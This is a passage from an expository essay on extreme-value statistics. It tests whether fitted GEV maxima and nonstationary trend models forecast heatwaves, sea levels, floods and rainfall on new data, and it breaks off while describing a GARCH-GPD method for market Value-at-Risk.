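If the location μ follows global temperature, the maximum rises with it and stays σ/|ξ| above it.

Analysts can't observe the fitted maximum directly, so they infer it from how quickly large values become rarer. A modest change in the shape parameter can move it by several degrees. Philip and colleagues' fit that included 2021 had a scale of about 1.7 °C. With that scale, the maximum is 4.25 °C above the location parameter for a shape of −0.4, 8.5 °C for −0.2 and 17 °C for −0.1. Changing the shape from −0.4 to −0.2 raises the maximum by about as much as the heatwave exceeded it.

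The true value could therefore lie much further above the estimate than below it, and a symmetric margin such as ±1.3 °C hides this. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023) found that the usual symmetric intervals are inadequate and misleading for GEV parameters and return levels (*Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?*).

Some planners still use the fitted maximum as a worst case. Werner, Cozian and colleagues (2026), in *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure*, call it a "hard limit" on the temperatures that French power equipment could face. They combine 28 climate models with observations, which provides much more information than a single station record. They estimate that the south-western region of Occitanie could reach 57 °C by 2080 under high emissions. They give the uncertainty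 as an interquartile range, so there is a one-in-four chance that the maximum itself is above that range.

### Krakauer's 5,400 forecasts

People study a particular heatwave because it was extraordinary, so it cannot show how often temperatures exceed a fitted maximum. Krakauer chose places and years without reference to any particular event. He used the annual maximum temperatures for 1940–2023 in 100 populated land grid cells at least 10° apart. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

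The expanding window described earlier, which starts with 30 years, gave 54 one-year-ahead forecasts per cell and 5,400 in all. In year t the location was

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁[T(t) − T̄]

where T(t) is that year's global mean temperature and T̄ is a historical average. Krakauer re-estimated μ₀, μ₁, the scale and the shape for every forecast. The median μ₁ was around 1.4, which means that the hottest day of the year warmed about 40% faster than the global mean. The shape was negative in 91% of the fits, with a median of about −0.22.

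In 33 of the 5,400 cases, the outcome was above the fitted GEV's maximum. Near Adelaide, for example, the fitted maximum for 2019 was 312.3 K (39.2 °C), but the temperature reached 312.6 K that December. Each such outcome has an infinite log score, so a single one makes the total infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

Short records alone could plausibly account for all 33 failures in 5,400 (0.6%), even if the GEV is the right model. In the *Reference Charts* simulations, some new values exceeded the fitted maximum even though the model was exactly right. Interpolating on logarithmic scales between the simulated rates for 10 and 200 observations gives an average of about 0.6% for records of 30 to 83 years. The interpolation is crude, and the close match is partly luck.

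### Gumbel, GEV and a blend of the two

Krakauer scored two other models on the same forecasts, the Gumbel distribution and the blended GEV. Castro-Camilo, Huser and Rue (2021), in *Practical strategies for GEV-based regression models for extremes*, designed the blend for positive shapes, where the hard limit is a lower one, and Krakauer extended it to negative shapes. Its distribution function is

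F(x) = GEV(x)^p(x) × Gumbel(x)^(1 − p(x))

The analyst picks two quantile levels, a and b, where b is slightly lower, and chooses the Gumbel's location and scale so that the two distributions agree at both levels. The weight p(x) is 1 below the b quantile, falls smoothly between the two quantiles, and is 0 above the a quantile.

With a = 0.90, b = 0.89 and the median shape of −0.22, the blend gives a chance of about 1 in 850 that a year's maximum exceeds the upper limit of its GEV component. This chance rises as the GEV's limit tightens, reaching about 1 in 110 with a shape of −0.4.

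| Model | Total log score | Average per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GEV | infinite | infinite |
| Gumbel | 9,132 | 1.691 |
| Blended GEV, worst setting shown | 8,786 | 1.627 |
| Blended GEV, best setting shown | 8,730 | 1.617 |

The GEV fits the training data at least as well as the Gumbel in all 5,400 windows, because the Gumbel is the special case of the GEV with shape zero. But it scores infinitely worse than the Gumbel on the new data, because it assigns zero probability to records above its fitted maximum.

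The GEV ranks last only because it extends its negative shape all the way to a hard limit, so its rank doesn't show that the Gumbel describes heat better. The blended GEV also estimates a shape, keeps it over most of the range, and beats the Gumbel by 346 to 402 units. The negative shape, which the Gumbel lacks, is evidently useful for describing ordinary years.

Averaged over 5,400 forecasts, the blend's log score beats the Gumbel's by 0.064 to 0.074 per forecast. This means the blend gave the actual outcome a density about 7% higher, as a geometric average. The gain is small for any single year, but over 54 years at one location it multiplies the probability density of the whole sequence by roughly 30 to 55.

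Krakauer reports no standard errors, but they can be estimated roughly. When two densities are this close and one is near the truth, the variance of the loss differential is about twice its mean, which here gives a standard deviation of just under 0.4. If the 5,400 forecasts were independent, the gap would be more than ten standard errors from zero. The forecasts are not independent, because a hot year can affect many cells at once. By the same calculation, the gap would still exceed two standard errors as long as the forecasts contained more information than about 120 independent ones.

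### Does the ranking depend on the design?

Krakauer used only the log score. The CRPS would have been finite for all three models and would hardly have separated the GEV from the blend. For example, if a GEV has shape −0.22 and the outcome is 0.2 scale units above its maximum, its log score is infinite, but its CRPS is about 3.8 scale units, only about 0.02 higher than that of a blend with the same parameters and a = 0.90. In ordinary years the two forecasts are nearly identical, and the blend's longer tail makes its CRPS very slightly worse. Over all the forecasts, either one could have the better CRPS by a negligible margin, and both would probably beat the Gumbel. The GEV's last place thus depends on the log score. A forecast of zero probability matters to someone who has to decide whether 40 °C is possible, but the CRPS barely penalizes it.

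The location parameter for each forecast year depends on that year's global mean temperature, which nobody knows until the year is over, so this is not strictly a backtest. An operational forecaster would have to predict the global mean as well, and an error of 0.1 °C in that prediction would shift the location parameter by about 0.14 °C at a typical cell. All three models had the same advantage, so their ranking would probably not change. However, their absolute scores are somewhat too good, and a real forecaster might have seen more than 33 outcomes above the GEV's maximum, because globally warm years would sometimes have been unexpected.

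Krakauer tried values of the blending level, a, from 0.75 to 0.975 and found the best scores between about 0.82 and 0.90. He compared them on the same 5,400 forecasts that he used to assess the blend, so the best total, 8,730, slightly overstates the blend's performance. The bias cannot be large, because the totals for all the settings differ by at most 56 units, or 0.01 per forecast. Even the worst setting beats the Gumbel by 346 units, so the blend's lead doesn't depend on the tuning, but the recommended range for a would need a test on other data.

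Krakauer mentions a Bayesian forecast, which can also remove the hard limit, as a possible extension but does not compare it with the blend. It is therefore unclear how much of the blend's success comes from the Gumbel tail itself and how much from simply allowing for values beyond an uncertain maximum.

### A sea-level record at Hilo

Krakauer repeated the exercise with annual maximum sea levels at Hilo, Hawaii, for 1970–2023. Each forecast required at least 30 years of data for fitting, which left 23 forecasts, for 2001 to 2023. The fitted GEV always had a negative shape parameter, and therefore an upper limit. In the forecast for 2020 that limit was 0.9143 m, but the water reached 0.916 m during a storm on 12 January.

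The level exceeded the GEV's fitted maximum by less than 2 mm, but the GEV's total log score was again infinite, as it would have been for an excess of a metre. The best-scoring blended forecast put the same level at around the 96th percentile, which would be exceeded about once in 25 years. The best a at Hilo was 0.75, below the best range for temperature, 0.82 to 0.90. Twenty-three forecasts from a single gauge are weak evidence about where blending should start, but they give no reason to treat the temperature range as a general rule.

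### Short records, warming and the choice of event

Philip and colleagues considered two explanations for the 2021 heatwave. It may have been a very rare event from the same distribution as earlier heatwaves, or feedbacks in the climate system may have amplified it. If feedbacks amplified it, a GEV that shifts steadily with global temperature is the wrong model. One regional record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

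Climate models offer a partial test, because researchers can run the same model many times and pool the results to find its true extremes. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2022), in *The challenges of assessing low-likelihood temperature extremes with empirical data*, used 184 runs of two related climate models, about 37,000 simulated years. They fitted a GEV to the earlier years of a single run and compared the fitted maximum with the next year's hottest day. The hottest day exceeded the fitted maximum in a large fraction of cases, mostly in the period of strong warming. The estimated shape parameter was consistently too negative before these exceedances. Bayesian estimation lowered the risk of an exceedance.

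So "impossible" heatwaves also occur in simulated climates when an analyst has only a short part of the record. This makes the first explanation more plausible for 2021 but doesn't rule out the second, because the climate models may also contain feedbacks.

*The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder and colleagues, 2023) finds that estimates from short records are generally too low for high return levels and too high for the return periods of rare heatwaves. Short samples produce such errors even in a stable climate, as the previous section showed, but Zeder and colleagues add that the biases have grown in recent decades as the warming signal has emerged. A likely reason is that forecasts are now made at the warm edge of the global temperatures in the training data, where there are the fewest observations for estimating the trend.

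They also describe a selection bias that arises when an extreme event prompts the analysis. Suppose 100 independent regions each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of an extreme heat event every year. The chance that at least one region has such an event in a given year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. If analysts study whichever region was hit, they will find a "1,000-year" event about once a decade, even though nothing unusual has happened.

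The analyst then has to decide whether to include the event in the fitting data. Including it adds a value that was not sampled at random, since the study would not exist without the event. Leaving it out does not fully solve the problem, because people notice events that shatter the local record, and these are more likely in places where earlier years happened to be mild. In simulations, Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023) found biased estimates whether the event was included or left out (*A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*).

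For the 2021 heatwave, the choice changed the answer completely. Philip and colleagues tried three versions:

- With data up to 2020 only, the event was impossible.
- With the same data, but rejecting every parameter set that made the event impossible, the fit to past years was noticeably worse and the return period was at least 10,000 years.
- With 2021 included, the return period was about 1,000 years, and the 95% interval extended down to 100 years.

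They used the last version, though they acknowledged that none was fully satisfactory. This was reasonable because the model had to give a nonzero probability to an event that had happened, but it meant the model was no longer being tested on unseen data. Krakauer's 0.6% is a better guide than Clarkson and colleagues' 41% to how often fitted maxima are exceeded in an ordinary year, because the 41% describes one event, at stations in the states and province that it hit hardest.

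Using more days per year can also lengthen the effective record. Clarkson and colleagues fitted a GPD to 419 to 639 hot days per station, compared with 71 annual maxima for the GEV. The 2021 maximum then had a nonzero probability at every station, with a return period of at most 559 years. But the return period was 10 years or less at 91.7% of stations, which looks far too short. At 41% of stations, the 2021 value was above the GEV's maximum, and therefore above all 71 earlier annual maxima after adjusting for warming. If hotter values came more than once in 10 years, the chance of seeing none in 71 years would be below 0.1%. The return periods may be too short partly because hot days come in runs and the model counts each day separately.

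### Borrowing from neighbouring stations

Data from nearby stations can also help make up for a short record, because those stations have similar climates and may have had extreme days in different years. Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2025), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, tested this on 7,992 stations with at least 50 years of data between 1901 and 2022. They withheld about 1,540 "unprecedented" values from more than 600,000 annual maxima. Each was at least four standard deviations above a typical annual maximum at its station and was supported by a reading nearby in space or time.

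The study compared four GEV models. The simplest fits each station separately and lets the distribution change only with greenhouse gases. The second adds drought and three large-scale climate patterns, including El Niño. The third makes the parameters vary smoothly between neighbouring stations, and the fourth also accounts for one heatwave hitting many stations at once. The study measured in-sample fit with WAIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC that also penalizes complexity. The table gives WAIC in thousands, and lower is better for both scores. The last column counts the withheld events that had at least a 90% probability of being below the fitted maximum.

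| Model | In-sample WAIC | Log score on withheld events | Events very likely below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single station, greenhouse gases | 2,085 | 10,090.5 | 16.2% |
| Single station, more covariates | 2,107 | 9,470.3 | 11.8% |
| Neighbouring climates | 2,254 | 8,097.5 | 93.9% |
| Neighbouring climates and shared heatwaves | 3,412 | 6,821.4 | 85.7% |

(The second WAIC follows from its published components; the printed total is 100,000 higher, apparently by mistake.)

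The two scores rank the models in opposite orders. Quantile plots did not reveal the problem, since Risser, Zhang and Wehner found strong evidence of a good fit for all four models. Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with weather forecasts in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*. The quantile plots looked good, but on 30% of land a 7,424-member ensemble produced hotter extremes than a GEV distribution extrapolated from a small ensemble.

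The station results are strong evidence that single-station maxima are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the spatial models forecast better. The withheld events came from the whole period, and the models could learn from years before and after each one, so this was an out-of-sample test but not a backtest. The simplest model failed to contain 84% of the events with confidence, but some of those failures occurred because the test removed the largest values, which lowers the fitted tails, especially at a station with no neighbours to offset this.

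The percentage in the last column is not a proper score either, because a Gumbel distribution has no maximum and would achieve 100% even if it forecast badly. The model with neighbouring climates alone has more events within its fitted maximum than the full model, but a worse log score on them.

The log scores also cover only extremes, which favours models that predict a lot of heat. The full model leads the simplest by about 2.1 per extreme event, but these events make up only 0.25% of the data. On the remaining maxima, WAIC implies that the simplest model would lead the full one by about 1.1 per observation and the neighbouring-climates model by about 0.14. A test on all annual maxima might therefore favour the simplest, single-station model.

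In the spatial models, data from neighbouring stations raised fitted maxima that were too low and lowered those that were too high. At some stations the single-station fits allowed temperatures more than 20 standard deviations above a typical annual maximum, which is physically implausible. In the full model the limit was mostly four to five standard deviations above it, and up to seven or eight in some inland regions.

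## Floods and rainfall: extrapolating fitted trends

In Krakauer's heat forecasts the location parameter followed global temperature, and at most places hot days have clearly warmed with the planet. Floods and heavy rainfall vary so much from year to year that a trend is harder to see. A stationary model keeps the same parameters for every year, while a nonstationary model lets at least one change with time or with a covariate such as carbon dioxide concentration. Nonstationary models usually fit past data better, and an engineer designing a culvert to last until 2080 may want to extend the fitted trend that far. But such extrapolations have often forecast worse than a model with no trend when hydrologists have tested them on later data.

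### How a trend enters the model

The simplest nonstationary GEV makes the location a straight line in time and leaves the scale and shape constant:

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

Every return level then rises by μ₁ a year, so a "100-year level" is defined only for a stated year. In the earlier rainfall example, the 100-year level was 137.6 mm. With μ₁ = 0.3 mm a year, it would be 146.6 mm after 30 years.

The stationary model is the special case μ₁ = 0, so adding the slope cannot worsen the in-sample fit. If there is no real trend, then by Hansen's rule fitting the slope lowers the log-likelihood of an equally long set of new data by half a unit on average. But the rule assumes that the new data cover the same range of the covariate, and future years lie outside the range of past ones.

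The cost of going outside that range is easy to work out for a normal distribution with standard deviation s and a line fitted by least squares to n years. The variance of the estimated slope is

12s² / [n(n² − 1)]

The resulting forecast error grows with distance from the middle of the fitting period. With n = 30, the squared distance averages 75 within the fitting period and 975 over the next 30 years, 13 times as much. The expected loss of log-likelihood over those 30 years is therefore about 6.5 units, compared with 0.5 within the fitting period. AIC's penalty for the extra parameter is one unit, however far ahead the forecast extends.

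Including a trend also narrows the fitted distribution. *Nonstationary frequency analysis of extreme precipitation* (Anzolin, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) fitted stationary and nonstationary GEV distributions to annual maximum daily rainfall at 777 gauges in southern Brazil. The nonstationary fits tended to have a smaller scale parameter, especially at gauges with a significant trend, because the moving location accounted for some of the spread. For example, a line that rises 20 mm over the record accounts for a variance of about 20²/12, or 33 mm². If the standard deviation of the maxima is 15 mm, the standard deviation around the line is 13.8 mm. If the trend then stops, the forecasts are centred in the wrong place and are also too narrow.

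Adding a trend to the model improved the in-sample fit, measured by the CRPS, at 78% of the Brazilian gauges and at 94% of those with a significant trend.

### American floods, split in half

The plainest out-of-sample check is a split-sample test, which fits the model to one part of a record and scores it on the rest. Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, did this with 1,250 records of annual maximum river discharge in the United States. They used the log-Pearson type III distribution, a three-parameter curve for the logarithm of the flow that is standard for American floods. They estimated its parameters from the first half of each record by Bayesian methods and compared three forecasts for the second half:

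- The stationary forecast used a single set of parameters for all years.
- The extrapolated forecast continued the fitted trend through the second half.
- The "updated stationary" forecast took the trend model's parameter values at the end of the first half and held them there.

The stationary forecasts did best overall, and extrapolation was rarely the best choice. But for rivers whose watersheds had physically changed during the fitting period, for instance through human activity, the updated stationary forecast was strongly preferable to both of the others.

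Holding a fitted trend at its last value limits the error when a river's floods change suddenly. Suppose new storm drains raise a river's average annual flood from 100 to 140 cubic metres per second halfway through a 30-year fitting period, and nothing changes afterwards. A stationary model averages the two halves and forecasts 120. A least-squares line treats the step as a steady rise of 2 a year and reaches 149 in year 30, which is 9 too high. Holding the forecast at 149 accounts for the past change without assuming more, whereas extending the line gives 209 by year 60.

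Luke and colleagues recommend the updated forecast for assessing current flood risk in altered watersheds. The analyst must know that the watershed has changed to use the forecast properly, and a trend in the floods alone is poor evidence of that.

### Rainfall records of more than 150 years

In *Projecting the future of rainfall extremes*, Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis (2020) moved the split between fitting and test data through time, so that the result at each site depended less on a single wet or dry decade. They collected the 60 longest daily rainfall records they could find, each covering more than 150 years, and forecast every 30-year period from the data before it. If the window moves one year at a time, a 150-year record provides 91 test periods. These periods overlap heavily, so they provide much less information than 91 independent tests would, but they show how a method's errors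 vary over more than a century.

Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis compared four forecasts. The first was the mean of the latest 30 years of data, and the second continued the least-squares line fitted to those years. The third and fourth were the same, but used all the data up to the forecast date. For each test period, they calculated the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the 30 annual values. The table gives this error averaged over all stations and, for the annual maxima, how much it typically varied between test periods at a station.

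| Forecast | Annual maxima: average error | Annual maxima: standard deviation of error | Annual totals: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of latest 30 years | 16.00 mm | 3.04 mm | 149.1 mm |
| Mean of all earlier years | 16.05 mm | 3.13 mm | 154.2 mm |
| Trend over all earlier years | 16.73 mm | 3.37 mm | 154.8 mm |
| Trend over latest 30 years | 18.76 mm | 4.74 mm | 174.7 mm |

Most of the 16 mm is year-to-year scatter that no forecast of the average could remove, so the gaps between methods matter more than they seem to. The 30-year trends forecast about as badly as lines fitted to pure noise. The recent trend did 17% worse than the recent mean, and the slope formula above gives about 19% worse for rainfall maxima drawn independently from a distribution that never changes.

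In an unchanging climate, the long mean should predict nearly 1% better than the recent mean, because it averages more years. Instead it did 0.3% worse for the maxima and 3% worse for annual totals, so average rainfall probably drifts, and recent years are a slightly better guide to the near future than distant ones.

In the 211-year Prague record, the errors of the 30-year trend could rise quickly and took longer to come back down than those of the means. A few very wet years near the end of a fitting window tilt the line upwards, and the forecast continues that tilt. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis tried two line-fitting methods that are less sensitive to outliers, but neither improved the forecasts. Extending the trends backwards to estimate the years before the fitting window gave even worse results.

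All four forecasts are only of the average annual maximum. Two models that predict the same average but different 100-year levels would therefore have the same error, and the error measure would not detect a change in variability. The test is strong evidence against extending 30-year rainfall trends, but it gives little guidance on how to estimate the tail.

### When a real trend is too weak to use

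A trend may be real even if a model that includes it does worse in such a test. Vogel and Kroll (2020), in *A comparison of estimators of the conditional mean under non-stationary conditions*, worked out when a regression line is more accurate than a simple average for the easier task of estimating the mean at the end of the record. If there is no trend, the line's squared error is three to four times that of the average, because uncertainty in the slope has the most effect at the ends of the data. If there is a trend, the average is biased, and the line is more accurate once that bias outweighs the line's extra uncertainty. The two are equally accurate when the trend is strong enough to give a one-sided significance level of about 17%.

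At that threshold, the true slope roughly equals the standard error of its estimate. If a straight trend continues unchanged, the break-even point is the same at any forecast horizon, because the bias from using the mean and the error from estimating the slope both grow in proportion to distance.

With 30 years of data, this requires a total change of 0.63 standard deviations. If the maxima have a standard deviation of about 16 mm, as the errors in the table suggest, the average has to rise by 10 mm. Warming should produce much less. Anzolin and colleagues cite evidence that extreme rainfall lasting a day or more increases by about 6–7% per degree, in line with the extra water vapour that warmer air can hold. At a station where the annual maximum averages 50 mm, warming of 0.2 °C per decade would therefore add about 2 mm in 30 years. That increase would matter to a drainage engineer, but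 an analyst who tried to estimate it from a single 30-year record would forecast worse than one who ignored it.

The analyst would need about 90 years of steady change at that rate, or more than 25 independent stations with the same trend, to break even.

Vogel and Kroll also consider a compromise, the mean of only the most recent part of the record. If that part has the optimal length, the regression line beats this mean only when the significance level is below about 5%. The optimal length depends on the true strength of the trend, which nobody knows in practice, and their formulas assume that the deviations from the line are independent. Still, their result helps explain why a 30-year mean did so well in the rainfall test even though it ignores trends.

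### Trends that appear without a cause

Wet years tend to cluster, and so do wet decades. Hydrologists call this long-term persistence and measure it with the Hurst parameter H, which is 0.5 for independent values and approaches 1 for very strong persistence. If s is the standard deviation of annual rainfall, the standard deviation of an n-year mean is s × n^(H − 1). For a 30-year mean, this gives 0.18s if H = 0.5 but 0.51s if H = 0.8. With strong persistence, 30-year averages therefore vary widely, and an analyst who sees only part of that variation can easily mistake it for a trend.

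Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis repeated their test on five artificial series of 10,000 values, built without a lasting trend and with H from 0.6 to 0.99. They also cut the series into pieces of 100 and 1,000 values to see the effect of record length. The recent mean predicted better than the recent trend at every level of persistence and every length. A trend fitted to all earlier data also did badly in the short pieces, but in the longer ones its slope flattened and its forecasts came close to those of the means. With long series and H above 0.7, the recent mean predicted better than the long mean, because values from the distant past were no longer relevant.

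The results for the 100-value pieces resembled those for real rainfall. Persistence is therefore enough to produce the ranking in the table, but the 30-year trend would also rank last if the values were independent. The experiment doesn't rule out a lasting trend in real rainfall.

Analysts often fit a trend because a test finds it statistically significant, but persistence also makes these tests less reliable. Standard tests assume that years are independent, so drift too often produces a significant result. Some versions correct for correlation between years, but it is hard to estimate accurately from short annual records. Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, found that test results for 250 American streams without major human impacts could change greatly when they estimated the correlation from daily flows instead. They conclude that analysts cannot use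 such tests to justify nonstationary models.

### Opposite verdicts in southern Brazil

Anzolin and colleagues scored whole distributions rather than averages, and their results are less one-sided. They took the 358 gauges with at least 40 years of data, fitted the GEV to the first 30 years, and ran Luke and colleagues' three-way comparison on the remaining years. They used the CRPS to score forecasts made with the best-fitting parameters. They also used the Bayes factor, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the data after averaging over the uncertainty in their parameters.

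The table shows results for gauges with a persistent trend, meaning one that was significant both in the first 30 years and in the full record. The extrapolated trend had the best CRPS at 65% of gauges, the updated stationary forecast at 21%, and the stationary forecast at 14%. But the stationary forecast was best at 56% of gauges by the Bayes factor.

| Forecast | Best by CRPS | Best by Bayes factor |
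|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated trend | 48% | 16% |
| Updated stationary | 45% | 57% |
| Stationary | 7% | 27% |

Even these gauges give the trend an unfair advantage, because they are selected using the test years, which show where the trend persisted. A forecaster at year 30 would not have had that information, so the 16% in the last column is more striking.

Anzolin and colleagues trust the Bayes factor more because, they argue, the CRPS does not penalize complexity. This argument is good in-sample but weaker on new data, where a model that has fitted noise already forecasts worse. A better reason is that the Bayes factor accounts for uncertainty in the slope, while the plug-in forecast does not. *Stationarity is undead* (2015) had already warned that this added uncertainty can cancel the benefit of a more realistic model. For the test years, the Bayes factor uses each model's posterior from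 the first 30 years as its prior, so its logarithm equals the difference in total log score between forecasts that are updated every year.

The criteria use different scores and treat parameters differently, so the study can't show which difference reversed the ranking. Counting wins also doesn't account for the size of each win or loss. A trend forecast that wins narrowly at most gauges but loses heavily at a few can have a high percentage of wins and a worse average score.

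The CRPS result is nevertheless evidence for trends in this region. Fitted rainfall extremes rose at 73% of the gauges, and forecasts of further increases were often closer to what happened. But neighbouring gauges record the same storms and wet decades, so 358 gauges provide far fewer than 358 independent tests of whether trends continue.

Trends had less support in *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025), where one time-varying model had a slightly worse log-likelihood and no better CRPS than its stationary competitor.

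### A British study that favours nonstationary models

Some studies are much more favourable to nonstationary flood models. *Linear, nonlinear, parametric and nonparametric regression models for nonstationary flood frequency analysis* (Chen, Papadikis and colleagues, 2023) compares several kinds of trend at 161 British catchments and recommends fractional polynomials, which are smooth curves built from a few powers of the covariate, including fractional and negative ones. A trade-press account of the study, Envirotec's *Nonstationary models help better predict floods, says group*, presents the method as more reliable for predicting flood frequency than the models now in use.

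Chen and colleagues ranked the models by how often a goodness-of-fit test rejected them. The test rejected fractional polynomials least often, followed by cubic splines, and rejected straight lines and cubic polynomials most often. As expected, a flexible curve follows a century of ups and downs better than a straight line does. Luke and colleagues asked whether a trend fitted to one half of a record forecasts the other half better than no trend. The two studies are compatible because rejection rates measure fit, not forecasting accuracy. A fractional polynomial could describe the history of a British river very well and still trend in the wrong direction after the last observation.

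Chen and colleagues also tried models in which floods depend on precipitation instead of time, and the test rejected these more often. Such models have a sounder physical basis, but forecasting floods with them requires forecasting precipitation first.

### Can past windows stand for a warming climate?

One objection to all these backtests is that the future may not resemble any window in the past. The atmosphere now contains far more carbon dioxide than it did for most of the last 150 years, and a method that worked in 1900 may no longer work. After severe flooding in the American Midwest in August 2026, Sommer (2026), in *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps*, reported that extreme rainfall there had already worsened and that climate experts expect it to keep intensifying. The US Geological Survey report *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the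 North-Central United States* cites studies that identify regional changes in climate as a main driver of changing peak flows.

Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis looked for signs in their data that warming had made rainfall trends more persistent. At 52 stations, they compared forecasts of annual maxima for four periods between 1900 and 2009. If trends had become more persistent, trend forecasts should have improved in the last period, 1980–2009. The trend forecasts did not improve then, and they did best in 1960–1989.

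This check is weaker than it looks. The trends used to predict 1980–2009 were fitted to 1950–1979, when global temperature changed little, so they could hardly have picked up the effect of warming that mostly came later. A fairer test would fit trends to the years since about 1980 and score them on the following decades, which are not over yet.

Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis also argue that a stationary model can be adequate even if the climate is changing. They cite a 2019 experiment by De Luca, Petroselli and Galasso, who added trends of the size expected from climate scenarios to a simulator of rainfall over periods shorter than an hour. Over longer periods, the variability hid the trends, and a stationary extreme-value model described the results adequately. This argument is sensible for a short planning horizon. But over 80 years, a rise too small to detect in the past could add up to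 more than a drainage system can handle, and the stationary model would not predict it.

### Pooling stations on the Gulf Coast

If one station is too noisy to reveal a trend of the expected size, many stations together might do better. Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin (2025), in *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall*, tested this on annual maximum daily rainfall at 181 stations along the western Gulf Coast of the United States, with data from 1889 to 2022. They replaced time with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, x(t), and let both the location and the scale depend on it:

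μ(t) = a + b·x(t)

log σ(t) = c + d·x(t)

Carbon dioxide, the physical cause, has risen much faster in recent decades than before, so this trend steepens over the same period instead of following a straight line in time. Its coefficients also allow rainfall extremes to become both larger and more variable.

Lu and colleagues compared three models. The first estimated all parameters separately at each station. The second pooled the stations by letting a, b, c and d vary smoothly across the map, and used one shape parameter for the whole region. The third was pooled the same way but had no trend. They fitted each model to the odd years and scored it on the even years, then did the reverse. The scores below are averages per observation, and lower is better.

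| Score | Single station, with trend | Pooled, with trend | Pooled, no trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.9903 | 1.9495 | 1.9322 |
| CRPS | 0.2809 | 0.2574 | 0.2548 |
| Quantile loss, 90% | 0.5211 | 0.4712 | 0.4671 |
| Quantile loss, 98% | 0.2219 | 0.1680 | 0.1689 |
| Quantile loss, 99% | 0.1508 | 0.1018 | 0.1027 |

Without pooling, the trend model was the worst on every score. With half the years removed, some stations had only 15 observations left for fitting, and the estimated effect of carbon dioxide varied widely even between neighbouring stations. Pooling closed about 70% of the trend model's gap to the stationary model in log score and 90% in CRPS. For the 98% and 99% quantiles (the 50- and 100-year levels), the pooled trend model scored slightly better.

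It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better trends. The pooled models also share a single shape parameter, the hardest parameter to estimate from a short record, and sharing it would by itself improve forecasts of the tail. The comparison doesn't include a stationary model fitted to each station separately, which would have helped to distinguish the two effects.

The pooled trend model's lead in the tail is also fragile, because it is less than 1% and depends on the few observations above the 98% and 99% quantiles. One hurricane can produce the year's highest rainfall at many stations, so those observations come from even fewer storms. Lu and colleagues describe the two pooled models as comparable, and the scores don't support a stronger claim.

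They nevertheless make a good case that heavy rainfall has increased. In the pooled model, return levels rose by 10–35% across the region between 1940 and 2022, and the pattern is spatially consistent, unlike that of the single-station fits. An analyst who accepts this has a reason to prefer the pooled trend model for estimating present risk, even though its average scores are no better than the stationary model's.

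The odd-even test doesn't show how well the model forecasts, because it never requires extrapolation. When the model predicts rainfall for 1987, it has already been fitted to data from 1986 and 1988, so even a spurious trend adds little error. Lu and colleagues use the same model to project return levels to 2050 under an emissions scenario, and find that they will exceed current US design estimates at most locations. Testing such a projection would require fitting the pooled model only to data up to, say, 1990 and scoring it on the next three decades.

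## Stock-market losses: re-estimating risk models day by day

A record of annual maxima grows by one value a year, but a stock market produces about 250 daily returns in that time. Researchers can therefore refit a risk model thousands of times and check each forecast against the next trading day's return. But the distribution of losses changes much faster than a climate does. After months of calm, prices can start moving several per cent a day within days.

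### VaR, expected shortfall and changing volatility

Losses are positive numbers here, so a fall of 3% is a loss of 3. The 1% Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on 1% of days. It doesn't measure how large the losses are on those days, so two portfolios can have the same VaR of 3% even though one loses an average of 3.5% on those days and the other 8%. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on days when the loss exceeds VaR. Sasaki and Omori (2026), in *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models*, note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, now uses ES instead of VaR to determine capital for market risk.

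The simplest extreme-value estimate fits one GPD to past losses above a threshold u. If a fraction q of days exceed u, the two measures at probability α are

VaR = u + (σᵤ/ξ) [(q/α)^ξ − 1]

ES = (VaR + σᵤ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

The second formula requires ξ below 1, because otherwise the mean is infinite. Hambuckers, Sun and Trapin (2023) point out in *Measuring tail risk at high-frequency* that this classical approach treats losses as independent draws from one distribution, and that changing volatility violates this assumption.

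Suppose returns are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation (the volatility) is 0.8% on calm days, which make up four-fifths of all days, and 2% on turbulent days. Losses then exceed a fixed VaR of 3.29% on 1% of all days, as intended. The chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 50,000 on a calm day and 5% on a turbulent one. The correct VaR would be 1.86% on calm days and 4.65% on turbulent days. Turbulent days tend to come together, so the exceedances do too. The fixed VaR is too low when the risk is highest, and more data would make its estimate more precise without correcting this.

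### The two-stage method of McNeil and Frey

In 2000 McNeil and Frey proposed using a volatility model for the day-to-day changes and a GPD for the tail of what remains. *How Accurate are Modern Value-at-Risk Estimators Derived from Extreme Value Theory?* (Auer and Mögel, 2016) applies this method to 1,000-day windows in the following steps, written here for losses.

1. Fit a model for the mean and volatility to the losses in the window. The usual choice for volatility is GARCH(1,1), in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and today's surprise: σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + a(xₜ − μₜ)² + bσ²ₜ. Here xₜ is the loss, μₜ its forecast mean, and ω, a and b are estimated.
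2. Divide each day's surprise by that day's volatility, zₜ = (xₜ − μₜ)/σₜ. If the model is right, these standardized residuals all come from one distribution.
3. Fit a GPD to the largest 10% of the residuals, which is 100 values.
4. Apply the VaR and ES formulas above to get both measures for the residuals.
5. Multiply each by tomorrow's forecast volatility and add tomorrow's forecast mean.
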